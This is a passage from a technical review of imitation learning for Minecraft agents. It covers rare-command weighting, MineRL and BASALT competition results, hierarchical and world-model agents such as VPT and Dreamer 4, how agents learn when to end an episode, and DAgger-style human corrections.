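Kanervisto and colleagues tried weighting rarer commands more heavily in the loss, a standard remedy for rare categories. They also tried under-sampling, which discards examples that contain only common actions. Neither improved their results, though they don't report the scores or the weights they used.

A short calculation suggests why. If players give a command with probability p in some situation, and its examples count w times as much as the others, the policy with the lowest loss gives it the probability

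wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose the weight w is 10,000, to compensate for a command that appears in 0.01 per cent of ticks. If players who carry a table place it on 1 per cent of ticks, the agent will place it with 99 per cent probability, which may be useful. But if players accidentally put away their pickaxe once in 10,000 ticks, the agent will do so half the time. This happens because the weights depend on rarity, and useless commands are as rare as essential ones. Discarding common examples changes the odds in the same way and also removes most of the examples of walking and chopping.

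The team had more success with label smoothing, which trains the network as if players occasionally chose the options they did not choose. The team used it mainly to keep the network from neglecting rare commands. By the usual formula, their setting of 0.005 gives each of the seven placing options, including "none", a probability of at least about 0.0007, which is enough for an agent to try each one about every five minutes. Label smoothing also makes harmful commands more likely in the same way, including putting away the tool.

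Team WinOrGoHome, second in the 2021 research track, instead gave more weight to ticks on which the inventory or the item in hand changed a lot. A craft command changes the inventory only when it succeeds. The team's cloned agent scored 22.97, but the team also made other changes, including lowering the learning rate during training and adding a second training task, predicting future reward. Kanervisto and colleagues report no test of the weighting alone, so it is a plausible but unproven fix.

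Another team, MajiManji, tried to separate necessary commands from merely rare ones. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* reports that the team counted a command as necessary if players used it few times in total but at least once in most episodes. Crafting a pickaxe would pass this test, unlike an occasional slip. The organisers report that the agent then occasionally tried a necessary command at random, in case its learned policies never did. It scored only 2.49 in 2020, but the whole system was weak, so the score is little evidence of how well the rule worked.

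### Scores from 2019 to 2021

The table shows selected final scores from the track that banned hand-written behaviour. "Practice" means the agent also learned by playing the game during training.

| Year | Team | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | Hierarchy, recordings and practice | 61.61 |
| 2019 | mc_rl | Recordings only | 42.41 |
| 2019 | i4DS | Cloning, then practice | 40.80 |
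| 2019 | UEFDRL | Cloning | 17.90 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | Hierarchy, recordings and practice | 39.55 |
| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | Cloning | 13.29 |
| 2020 | NoActionWasted | Entered in the imitation-only track | 12.79 |
| 2021 | X3 | Hierarchy, recordings and practice | 76.97 |
| 2021 | WinOrGoHome | Cloning | 22.97 |
| 2021 | SneakySquids | Cloning | 14.35 |
| 2021 | JBR_HSE | Cloned parts, chosen by a controller that practised | 10.33 |

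HelloWorld was originally second in 2020. The organisers later disqualified the team above it, which had scored 72.51, for breaking the rules.

Every year, the best score came from a team that combined recordings with practice. The best entry trained only on recordings got about two-thirds of the winner's score in 2019 and about a third in 2020 and 2021. No agent in this track obtained a diamond. Milani and colleagues write that the top agent of 2019 reached "the penultimate prerequisite item", which is the iron ingot in the reward table. The best cloned agent of 2020 ended most games with a crafting table or a stick.

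The competition became more restrictive after 2019, so the drop in scores does not mean that agents got worse. From 2020, teams had less training time, and the organisers scrambled the actions and inventories, so teams could no longer give crafting a separate output or remove useless commands by name. The average score of the top nine teams in the first round dropped from 31.77 to 8.13. The 2020 and 2021 competitions had similar restrictions, so their scores are easier to compare with each other, although Lin and colleagues report that an update to the game software lowered many teams' final scores in 2021.

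Cloned agents also differed greatly within a single year. The team mc_rl, whose members included Amiranashvili and colleagues, scored more than twice as much as UEFDRL in 2019 without any practice in the game. Milani and colleagues describe its entry as hierarchical, but the team's own later account describes a single network. With that later version, the researchers measured what each design choice contributed:

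| Network | Mirrored images | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3 convolutional layers) | Yes | 27.9 |
| Medium | Yes | 39.2 |
| Large | Yes | 49.7 |
| Large, with twice as many channels | Yes | 53.4 |
| Large | No | 28.8 |

Mirroring the images and turns in half the training examples raised the large network's score by 73 per cent. Mirrored images give the network new practice in finding and approaching trees, but hardly any in deciding when to craft. Rare commands therefore cannot fully explain the plateau, and agents also lose many episodes while looking for materials.

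The researchers' best agent, which combined the large network with the extra tree-chopping recordings, averaged 74.5 points. It usually made a stone pickaxe, but only sometimes an iron ingot, and an iron pickaxe in about 1 per cent of episodes. The score is not directly comparable with the competition results because the researchers used different textures and picked the best of three runs.

The agent also had to sample its actions. When it always took the most likely action, it performed worse than an agent trained with a different loss. A likely reason is that a rare command seldom has the highest probability at any one moment, so an agent that always takes the most likely action may never choose it.

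### Dividing the chain into stages

X3's system, which Lin and colleagues describe, is hierarchical. It has a separate policy for each stage of the chain and a controller that chooses between them. The team built it as follows:

1. Cut each recording at the points where the player earned a reward. If two rewards usually follow closely, as when a player crafts several items in a row, treat them as one stage. This gave seven stages.
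2. Train the controller to tell from an inventory which stage a player was in.
3. Sort the actions within each stage into a small number of groups, and train a policy for that stage alone.
4. During play, let the controller read the inventory and hand control to the matching policy.

Cutting the recordings into stages makes rare commands a larger share of the data for the stages that need them. Suppose players take 20 seconds, or 400 ticks, to get from their first log to a wooden pickaxe. The command to craft the pickaxe then fills 0.25 per cent of that stage, 25 times its share of the whole dataset. X3 also reduced this stage to five groups of actions, and a player needs five kinds of command to complete it: craft planks, sticks, a table and the pickaxe, and place the table. With so few options, a policy is unlikely to neglect any of them.

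Splitting the task into stages also lets a team choose a different training method for each one. The table shows X3's methods and how often its agent completed each stage it reached. It also includes HelloWorld's 2020 agent, SEIHAI, for comparison. The last column shows X3's rates multiplied together.

| Stage | X3's training | SEIHAI | X3 | X3, share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Imitation with practice | 64% | 92% | 92% |
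| Wooden pickaxe | Cloning, ten policies voting | 79% | 96% | 88% |
| Stone | Recordings only | 78% | 96% | 85% |
| Furnace | None: random choice among three action groups | 85% | 87% | 74% |
| Iron ore | Reinforcement learning | 23% | 46% | 34% |
| Iron pickaxe | None: random choice among three action groups | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Diamond | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

X3's agent learned the wooden pickaxe and stone stages from recordings, without any practice, and completed each 96 per cent of the time. Recordings can therefore be enough to teach the step where the single-network clones stalled, if the training data contain little else.

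These rates seem to come from the team's own tests. If the furnace stage includes the stone pickaxe, the rates give an average score of about 114 points. That is consistent with the scores above 100 that Lin and colleagues report from their training runs, but not with the 76.97 on the organisers' server.

X3's agent usually stopped at iron. It has to dig down and search for the ore, and the recordings show many different ways to do that, so the agent learned this stage by practice, with two aids. One part of its network learned which areas of the image each action changes, which helped the agent focus on, for example, the block it was about to hit. A second network learned to tell situations in the agent's successful attempts from those in its failures, and rewarded the agent for returning to the promising ones. Removing either aid lowered the score, and removing the first lowered it more.

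The low success rate for the iron pickaxe may partly result from where the stages end. The agent earns its reward for iron ore when it picks up the first piece, but an iron pickaxe requires three ingots. An agent that stops mining too soon cannot finish the next stage, even if it crafts well.

Other hierarchical entries did much worse. JBR_HSE cut each recording into parts of equal length and cloned a separate policy from each part. A controller then learned by trial and error which policy to run next. The team had expected trial and error to work well for a few high-level choices and imitation to work better for detailed movements. Its system seemed better than pure imitation in the team's own comparison, but it scored 10.33, less than half the score of WinOrGoHome's single cloned network. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, longer parts produced better policies but left the controller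 with less practice. Cutting by time also mixes tasks, because a fast player may already be mining stone while a slow one is still looking for a tree.

Dividing the task by reward does not guarantee a high score either. Two 2020 teams, Rabbits and MajiManji, did this and trained a policy for each stage, but scored 5.16 and 2.49. HelloWorld also divided the task by reward, but tested several learning methods for each stage and kept the best one. It scored much higher, which suggests that the choice of method within each stage matters as much as the division.

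### What VPT could make

In VPT's interface, crafting takes a rare sequence of precise mouse movements instead of a rare command on a single tick. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds, or 970 actions, to make a crafting table from an empty inventory. Baker and colleagues tested how far VPT got after different kinds of training:

| Training | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Cloning on about 70,000 hours of video | Crafting table, about once in five hours of play |
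| Then cloning on early-game videos | Crafting table, 2.5 times as often |
| Then, instead, cloning on recordings of house-building | Stone tools |
| Reinforcement learning straight after the first cloning | Iron ore and furnace |
| Early-game videos, then reinforcement learning | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of episodes |

Fine-tuning VPT on the early-game videos made it better at what it could already do, but added no new items. Fine-tuning it on the house recordings taught it to place a crafting table, open it, make wooden tools, mine stone and make stone tools. There were only about 420 hours of these recordings, compared with about 3,000 hours of early-game video. But the hired players commonly spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, so these otherwise rare steps appeared unusually often. The recordings also contained the players' real key presses, whereas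 a model had predicted those for the videos, so better labels may account for part of the gain.

Reinforcement learning extended the chain furthest because it rewarded each new item directly. It still depended on the earlier cloning, because reward can make a rare action more common only if the agent occasionally tries it. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. Baker and colleagues think the agent without early-game fine-tuning got stuck at smelting iron because it was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials.

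### How far more data moved the plateau

Baker and colleagues also trained models on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Models collected more logs as the data increased, but they began to make crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours, about ten times as much play as the entire dataset used in the diamond competitions. Even with all 70,000 hours, models without fine-tuning got no further than crafting tables.

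Extra data made a bigger difference after the researchers fine-tuned each model on the house recordings. Models made crafting tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often when the first stage of training used all 70,000 hours, and only the model trained on that full set made stone tools. But the models also differed in other ways. The one trained on the full set had half a billion parameters, while all the others had 71 million. Models trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from real key presses, and those trained on more learned from guessed ones.

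Longer training had a similar delayed benefit. Without fine-tuning, VPT's play stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but later checkpoints continued to give better results after fine-tuning. The model was apparently still learning about crafting, even though it didn't craft more before fine-tuning. This fits the cloning loss, which trains a model to craft as rarely as the people in the videos do.

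Removing unsuitable video helped more than keeping a larger amount. The same team trained two small models with the same computing budget, one on 14,785 hours of unfiltered early-game video and the other on 2,094 hours with other game modes and frames with logos or overlays removed. The model trained on filtered video made about ten times as many crafting tables and was the only one to make some wooden tools.

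Results from NetHack also suggest that scale helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* reports that larger models and more data narrowed the gap between the imitator and the expert, but the game remains hard for AI systems.

### Diamonds without practice in the game

Later systems reached diamonds by learning from reward inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, the first agent to obtain diamonds from scratch without human recordings or a curriculum that adjusts the training tasks as the agent learns. Every Dreamer agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of practice. Several other methods reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Dreamer's practice was over twelve times the limit in the diamond competitions, so its success does not show how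 far recordings can replace practice, which those competitions were meant to test.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the practice in the game altogether. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from a fixed set of recordings and was the first to obtain diamonds in this way. It plays from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, and the task takes more than 20,000 actions. The researchers report that it did substantially better than the VPT agent trained only on recordings, with 100 times less data. Training has three phases:

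1. A network learns to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. Most of the video can lack recorded actions, because the network needs only a small amount of video with them to learn what the controls do.
2. The same network learns to predict the players' actions and rewards for a given task. The policy at this point is a clone.
3. The policy plays inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. The network predicts the result of each action and the reward, and the policy learns from these imagined episodes.

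In the third phase, the program makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to the clone from the second phase. Unlike plain cloning, this training can make an essential command common even if players rarely gave it, provided that the world model predicts the command's effect correctly.

Learning from reward is also difficult over long chains of steps. Dreamer 4 multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 231 steps away counts for half its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 5 per cent. The reward for a diamond 20,000 steps away has practically no influence on how the agent learns to collect its first log. The agent has to learn from nearer rewards, and its policy takes the current task as an input.

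Giving the world model the task as an input could have caused a form of causal confusion. Diamonds appear more often in recordings labelled with the task of finding one, so the model might have predicted a diamond whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by withholding the task from the part of the network that predicts the next image, so that only the agent's actions can change what it predicts.

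The world model can still make errors. If it predicts that a pickaxe will appear when the agent lacks the wood, the policy can learn to rely on a move that fails in the real game. Penalising the policy for departing from the clone reduces this risk, as does starting each imagined episode from a recorded moment. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the real game, so its model was accurate enough to be useful along the whole chain of steps to a diamond.

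*JARVIS-VLA* (2025) starts instead from a large model that already handles images and text, and trains it further to play with a keyboard and mouse. The model's earlier training text may have explained that players must place a crafting table on the ground before they can use it to make a pickaxe, whereas a network trained only on recordings has to infer this from a few hundred examples.

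## Getting the agent to signal that it has finished

An agent in the diamond competitions never had to decide when to stop, because the episode ended as soon as it obtained a diamond. A BASALT agent has to end the episode itself, by throwing a snowball in 2021 or pressing Escape in 2022. Milani and colleagues explain that Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers treat the agent's view at that moment as its photograph. If the agent is supposed to photograph a waterfall but ends the episode while facing a bare hillside, its photograph shows only the hillside. An agent that ends the episode too early cannot go back, and one that never ends it may damage its work or wander away from it before time runs out.

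### How rarely players end an episode

Players give the signal at most once per demonstration. The table shows an estimate of how rare the signal is in the 2022 recordings, based on the hours recorded and the share of episodes that players ended by hand.

| Task | Episodes ended by the player | Ticks recorded per ending |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 5,100 | 1,300 |
| Make a waterfall | 4,100 | 1,700 |
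| Pen animals | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| Build a village house | 720 | 8,500 |

The 2021 teams had at most 80 endings per task to learn from.

A clone may learn how rare the end action is without learning when players use it. If a player searches for the full three minutes and then presses Escape, the press takes up one tick in 3,600. A clone of such players might give Escape a probability of 1/3,600 on every tick, in a cave or in a meadow. If the agent always takes the likeliest action, it never ends the episode, because some other action always has a higher probability. If it samples, the chance that it has ended the episode by tick N is

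1 − (1 − 1/3,600)^N

The chance that the agent has ended the episode is 24 per cent after 1,000 ticks and 63 per cent after 3,600, so in the other 37 per cent of episodes it runs out of time. Most players find a cave before the 3,600-tick limit. At the recorded rate of one ending per 1,300 ticks, the chances are 54 and 94 per cent, and a tenth of episodes end within seven seconds.

This agent is no more likely to stop when it is inside a cave than when it is outside, so if it spends one tick in 50 inside a cave, only about one in 50 of its endings comes in the right place. Training also does little to correct this, because learning exactly when to press Escape would lower the agent's average loss by less than 0.003. As with crafting commands, it is therefore hard to tell from the loss whether the agent has learned.

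### What a well-trained clone would do

Malato and colleagues estimated that a cave is visible only in about the last two seconds, or 40 ticks, of a successful cave demonstration. They used the estimate to collect pictures of caves, but it also gives a rough idea of how often a good clone should press Escape. If players press Escape once in every 40 ticks on which they see a cave, a policy that sees only the current image minimises its loss by giving Escape a probability of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, on each of those ticks.

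An agent that samples from this policy and stays in the cave ends the episode within five seconds 92 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the most likely action never ends it, even though its predictions are as accurate as possible.

Sampling can make the agent stop too early, because it has a small chance of stopping on every tick of its search. If the policy gives Escape a probability of one in 10,000 on each tick outside caves, the agent ends 11 per cent of one-minute searches too early. At one in 1,000, that rises to 70 per cent. The risk is greater in longer tasks. Players take about six and a half minutes to build a house, and over that time even a probability of one in 10,000 per tick gives the agent a 54 per cent chance of stopping before the house is finished.

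### How the only example can disappear

Routine data processing can delete the end signal. If a team keeps only every fourth tick, it loses about three-quarters of the actions that last a single tick, so 60 demonstrations provide about 15 endings. The team can avoid this by marking a group of four ticks as an ending if any of the four contains the signal.

A filter for no-ops can do more damage by deleting the final tick, on which the player presses Escape. The player has often stopped moving by then, so the tick looks like a no-op if the filter checks only the movement keys, the mouse and the other ordinary controls. The training example that Milani and colleagues published with their recordings removes no-ops, so anyone adapting it should check that the final tick is kept.

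AIcrowd warned the 2021 teams that some demonstrations were longer than the time the agent would have. A clone that worked at the same pace as those players would run out of time before it reached the point where they stopped. The agent would also learn to end the episode in the middle of building if a script counted every press of Escape as an ending, including presses that only close the inventory.

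The agent's controls may also lack the end action, which is the Escape key. VPT chooses among 20 keys and buttons. The number of possible combinations reported by Baker and colleagues is consistent with three pairs of opposing keys, four independent keys, nine item slots and the inventory key. Minecraft's usual controls for walking, sneaking, sprinting, jumping, attacking, using items and dropping them account for all the paired and independent keys, so there appears to be no room for Escape. The 2022 baseline was built on VPT, and Milani and colleagues mention no additional output in their description of it. If the organisers did not add one, the baseline could not have ended an episode whatever the recordings contained, and its failure to stop would not be evidence against cloning.

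The team Voggite sampled rare actions more often during training, according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024). Giving rare actions more weight can replace one failure with the other. The earlier clone gives Escape a probability of 1/3,600 everywhere. If each ending were counted 3,600 times in training to make up for its rarity, the clone would give Escape a probability of about one half on every tick and would almost always end the episode within half a second.

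### Recognising the goal and remembering the work

In the cave task, the agent can usually decide whether to stop from the current image alone. The other three tasks also require it to know what it has already done. AIcrowd points out that an agent without memory cannot easily tell whether a waterfall is its own or a natural one. The house task is harder still, since the agent starts in or near a village of finished houses. If it learned to stop at the sight of a finished house, it could stop before placing a block. The agent also has to turn round to show the walls and roof, and no single image shows whether it has done so.

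The inventory can supply some of this memory. In the waterfall task, an empty bucket shows that the agent has poured the water. The 2021 interface gave agents information besides the image in every task except the cave search.

Obsidian's recurrent network learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode. Shah and colleagues write that this often made the difference between success and failure. They also report that training on longer sequences particularly helped with the waterfall task, which supports the idea that memory was responsible. But the agent also received its inventory and held item as input, and practised in the game through IQ-Learn. Its lead over the cloning baseline on this task was well within the uncertainty of the ratings.

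The agent's memory also has to last long enough. VPT's memory covers only 6.4 seconds, so if an agent pours its water and then walks for ten seconds to find a good view, the pouring may no longer be in its memory when it has to decide whether to stop.

### Requiring a minimum confidence

Obsidian's agent tended to end episodes too early, so the team let it stop only when the policy's probability for the end action was above a set threshold.

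In the cave example, the good clone gives Escape a probability of 2.5 per cent inside a cave and perhaps one in 10,000 outside. A threshold of 1 per cent would block every early ending and still let the agent stop in the cave. A threshold of 5 per cent, or a cautious-sounding 50 per cent, would also block endings in the cave, so the agent would never stop. The correct probability in the cave is low because players look around for a moment before they press the key, and even a perfect predictor could not identify the exact tick.

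Shah and colleagues do not give obsidian's threshold or compare the agent's performance with and without a threshold. IQ-Learn does not simply reproduce how often players act, so obsidian's probabilities may have been quite different from those in the example. A team can choose its own threshold by comparing, across held-out demonstrations, the highest end probability during the search with the highest in the last two seconds. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the policy has not learned when to stop, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

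### Stopping when a classifier sees a cave

KAIROS, the winner in 2021, used a separate classifier and a script, rather than its cloned policy, to decide when to signal that it had finished. The team trained the classifier to recognise 12 kinds of scene, including the inside of a cave. When it classified the scene as the inside of a cave with high confidence, the script took out the snowball and threw it.

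The main advantage of this method is that it provides more examples. A demonstration contains only one end signal, but a person can label every image that shows the inside of a cave. Goecks and colleagues labelled 81,888 images, and "inside a cave" made up 1.29 per cent of the labels, or roughly a thousand examples, compared with at most 80 recorded endings. They also showed the classifier rare scenes more often during training, which helps it learn to recognise them but may also make it report caves too often during play, where caves are rare.

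Mistaking something else for a cave is much worse than missing a cave. After a miss, the classifier can still detect the cave in the next image if the agent is still there, but a false detection makes the agent throw the snowball, which ends the episode.

Because the classifier checks so many images, even a low error rate can be too high. Malato and colleagues trained a cave classifier that was right on 97.89 per cent of its validation images, about half of which showed caves. They used it to score videos, not to stop an agent. If an agent had used it to decide when to stop, and each view without a cave had an independent 2.11 per cent chance of being misclassified, the first false alarm would have come after an average of 47 images, or 2.4 seconds.

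In practice, a classifier's errors are not independent, because successive images are so alike. It may make no mistakes while the agent crosses a meadow, then be wrong for as long as the agent is in a dark forest. Malato and colleagues had to remove images of dark forests from their cave images by hand, and a person checked every episode that they scored.

Requiring the classifier to label several images as a cave before the agent stops prevents brief false alarms. Malato and colleagues counted a cave as found only after 100 cave images in a row, or five seconds. As a rule for stopping, this could be too strict. If the classifier mislabelled 2.11 per cent of images independently, it would label every image correctly in only 12 per cent of 100-image stretches inside a real cave. Requiring 80 of the last 100 images would tolerate occasional misses, but neither rule would help if the classifier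 mistook a dark forest for a cave for five seconds. Waiting is also dangerous, since caves contain monsters that can kill the agent.

How confident the agent should be before it stops also depends on its chance of succeeding later. Let p be the probability that it is in a cave now, and V the probability that it will end the episode correctly later if it does not stop. If only a correct ending counts, the agent should stop when p is greater than V. V may be high early in the episode, partly because the agent can look at the same place again. V falls as time runs out, so the agent should need less confidence to stop. On the last tick V is zero, and the agent loses nothing by stopping.

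KAIROS's results do not show that its rule made the agent better at finding caves. The rule tells the agent to stop once it is inside a cave, so it helps little when the agent seldom reaches one. KAIROS's cave score in the competition was −0.23, about the same as the cloning baseline's. Goecks and colleagues also ran their own comparison with seven judges, in which their agent was rated 25.1 on the cave task, compared with 24.3 for plain cloning and 32.9 for people. The uncertainty on the first two ratings was about 1.2 each, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

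### Stopping on a timer

For the waterfall task, two teams used the agent's own actions, rather than what it saw, to decide when to end the episode. KAIROS's script poured the water, walked the agent forward, turned it round and threw the snowball. Voggite let a cloned policy play until it first chose "use", the command that pours the water. The program then turned the agent 180 degrees, moved it backwards for five seconds and ended the episode, according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*.

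Both programs record that the agent has given the command to pour its water, so they do not need to tell its waterfall from a natural one. But the command may not have had the intended effect. If Voggite's agent first pressed "use" while holding a pickaxe, the episode would still end five seconds later, with no waterfall.

Voggite scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, 0.66 more than the cloning baseline. But it also led by 0.64 on the cave task, where "use" did not trigger anything, so its lead on the waterfall task can't be attributed to the timer. The team had also changed other parts of the baseline, including how often training sampled rare actions.

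### Testing the decision to stop

Many tests of Minecraft agents do not measure whether an agent can stop. Malato and colleagues disabled the Escape key in their cave experiments because they expected cloned agents to ignore or misuse it. They also thought that leaving it enabled would favour their search agent, which could copy a single recorded press, while a large network fine-tuned on 10 to 100 recordings might never learn to press it. In the MineDojo tasks of killing a monster or collecting a log, success is defined by a fixed condition, so the agent does not have to judge when it has succeeded.

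A team can test stopping separately by starting the agent where the task is already complete, such as inside a cave, and counting how often it ends the episode within ten seconds. The team should repeat the test in places that only look right, such as a dark forest or beside a natural waterfall. For building tasks, if the agent has memory, a person or a recording replayed in the same world should first do the work while the agent's network receives the images, so that its memory includes the construction process as well as the result.

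The times at which an agent ends its episodes also help show whether it recognises that it has finished. Milani and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's time on a task with the players' average. The average alone is not enough, because an agent that stops at random can match it. Such an agent's episodes end most often at the very start, before most players would have had time to reach a cave.

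## Human corrections while the agent plays

Recordings lack examples of recovery, but a person can supply them by watching the agent play and showing it what to do once it is in trouble. In the original method, DAgger, the agent usually keeps playing while an expert names the right action for each situation it reaches. In a later variant, the person takes the controls and plays until the agent is out of trouble.

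### DAgger

Ross and colleagues named the method after "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let it play. In round i, the expert may choose the action on a random share βᵢ of the steps, so that a poor early policy does not spend whole episodes in places a better one would never visit.
3. For every situation in those episodes, record the action the expert would have taken, whatever the agent did.
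4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat for N rounds, and keep the version that does best in a validation test.

With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

As in the earlier bounds, J is the expected cost of an episode of T steps, and u is the most that one mistake can add to that cost. ε_N is the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u stays small and the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in plain cloning.

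The conditions are hard to meet in Minecraft. The proof requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, but a deep network's loss does not have this shape. The number of rounds required is also roughly proportional to uT, so a cave search of 3,600 ticks would need thousands. If players act on sounds that the agent cannot hear, no policy fits their labels well, so ε_N stays high however many rounds the team runs.

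In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues had a person label the steering for a kart on a floating race track, with one lap (about 1,000 examples) per round. A driver trained by behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger driver almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never did after 15.

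Their second test, in Super Mario Bros., is closer to the problem in Minecraft. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed what to do right beside one. Agents trained with DAgger learned to get free and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the expert play part of the time in early rounds gave a slightly better result (3,030 against 2,980), possibly because it avoided collecting many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. A Minecraft agent left in a pit for three minutes would produce 3,600 nearly identical situations to label.

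### From labels to takeovers

The Mario expert was a planning program, which can label any number of situations. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert was usually a program because it has to relabel every sample. This is a lot of work for a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that 30 seconds of robot control at 20 steps a second needs 600 labels.

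People also give poor labels when their actions have no effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that people steer by watching how the system responds. A Minecraft player turning towards the bank of a pond moves the mouse until the bank is centred on the screen. If the agent controls the view, the player cannot tell when to stop. Sharing control at random is little better, because the delayed response leads people to overcorrect.

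Kelly and colleagues therefore let the person decide when to take over and keep full control until they hand it back. The program records only the person's actions, adds them to the demonstrations and retrains the policy after each round. Kelly and colleagues do not prove a guarantee like DAgger's. They tested the method on cars weaving between obstacles. Each method started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 labels, and then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the clone left the road six times, DAgger left it once and the takeover method never did. Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few drives for a statistically reliable comparison. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, as the agent gained control, and they suspect that the human labels had got worse.

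### One correction in a pond

Suppose an agent searching for a cave walks into a pond and cannot get out because it keeps releasing the jump key. The table shows an invented example of a human correcting this mistake.

| Ticks | What happens | Who plays | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 | Crosses a meadow and enters the pond | Agent | Optional |
| 400–500 | Bobs against a steep bank | Agent | Leave out |
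| 500–510 | Nothing, while the person finds the keys | Person | Leave out |
| 510–590 | Turns to a lower bank, holds jump and forward, and climbs out | Person | Add |
| 590–630 | Walks away from the water | Person | Add |
| From 630 | Continues the search | Agent | Optional |

The correction adds 120 training examples. The last 40 are useful because an agent that regains control at the water's edge may turn round and fall back in. Training on the ten idle ticks would teach the agent to do nothing in water.

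The program has to store these examples in the agent's format. If the agent turns in fixed steps, the person should turn in the same steps, or slow mouse movements will disappear from the data. The person should also see roughly the same image the agent receives. Someone using a full-size screen may turn towards a low bank that is invisible in the agent's 64×64-pixel image, and the agent cannot learn when to make that turn.

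### Pausing, timing and weighting

Research versions of Minecraft can run slower than real time, so a person can pause the game to decide whether to step in. The robot system of Mandlekar and colleagues has a pause button for this purpose. Without one, people often have no time to inspect the agent's next action. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports this problem for every task it covers except a simple grid game. Once the person starts to play, the game should run at its normal 20 ticks a second. Otherwise their timing, such as how long they hold the jump key, may not suit the speed at which the agent plays.

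What the agent learns from a correction depends on when the person takes over. Taking over on the bank of a pond teaches the agent to avoid the water, while taking over after it has fallen in teaches it to get out. An agent that still falls in occasionally needs both kinds of correction. The person should hand back control soon after returning the agent to a familiar situation, because a long stretch of human play is just another demonstration. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that takeover methods tend to do well in tests, even though long stretches of human control can lead far from anything the policy would do itself.

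Researchers disagree about how to use the data from just before a human takes over. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes a robot system, Sirius, that deletes a short segment before each takeover because people need time to react, so the agent's last actions are probably mistakes. *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018) also cites reaction time, but as a reason to record that period, since the trouble began before the expert stepped in. The 2023 paper's own method keeps the segment but replaces the agent's actions with better ones inferred from what the person says. For a Minecraft agent with memory, a team could keep the images from before the takeover as input but leave the agent's actions from that period out of the loss. The agent would then learn to recover from a history that contains its own mistake, without learning to repeat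 it.

Mandlekar and colleagues also train on the agent's play from outside the takeovers. They argue that training only on the corrections may change the policy so much that it makes new mistakes elsewhere. They fill half of each training batch with corrections and half with other play. In two simulated tasks, threading a rod and loading a coffee machine, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstrations.

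Filling half of each batch with corrections may be too much for Minecraft. The 2022 cave recordings contain about 6.55 million ticks. With 18,000 ticks of corrections, each correction would appear 364 times as often as an ordinary example, and the network might memorise a few ponds. If corrections filled a tenth of each batch, the ratio would be 40. Corrections may need no extra weight in situations that the recordings hardly cover. If only 80 recorded ticks resemble the view from the pond, 120 ticks of corrections would make up 60 per cent of the examples for that view. Extra weight is more useful on the bank, where the recordings contain many players walking past.

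### What ten hours would buy

BASALT teams could use ten hours of human feedback, or 720,000 ticks of live play. An even split gives each task two and a half hours, or 180,000 ticks. The table shows how much full-length play a person could watch in that time.

| Task | Episodes watched live | Pairs of episodes compared |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 50 | 25 |
| Make a waterfall, or pen animals | 30 | 15 |
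| Build a village house | 12 | 6 |

The person spends most of the time watching. If they play for a tenth of the two and a half hours given to each task, they produce 18,000 ticks of corrections, enough for 150 escapes like the one from the pond. Labelling after the fact would yield less, because at one label a second the same two and a half hours would cover 9,000 ticks, or two and a half cave episodes.

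The value of 18,000 ticks of corrections depends on how much data the team already has. They add 0.3 per cent to the 2022 cave recordings. A team in 2021 with 60 one-minute cave demonstrations would have had 72,000 ticks, so the same corrections would have added 25 per cent.

An agent that asks for help could need much less watching, so one person could supervise several games. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a network that learns from earlier takeovers to predict when a person would step in, and requests help less often as the agent's actions come to match the person's. Kelly and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much several networks' predictions of the next action differed. In simulated driving, collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started in a high-uncertainty situation. This measure could miss a common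 Minecraft failure, though, because clones trained on the same pauses may all predict standing still. A simple check for an unchanging image would catch that. Monitoring remains a burden in robotics too, and *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which introduced Sirius, leaves this problem to future work.

### Takeovers with a cloned cave finder

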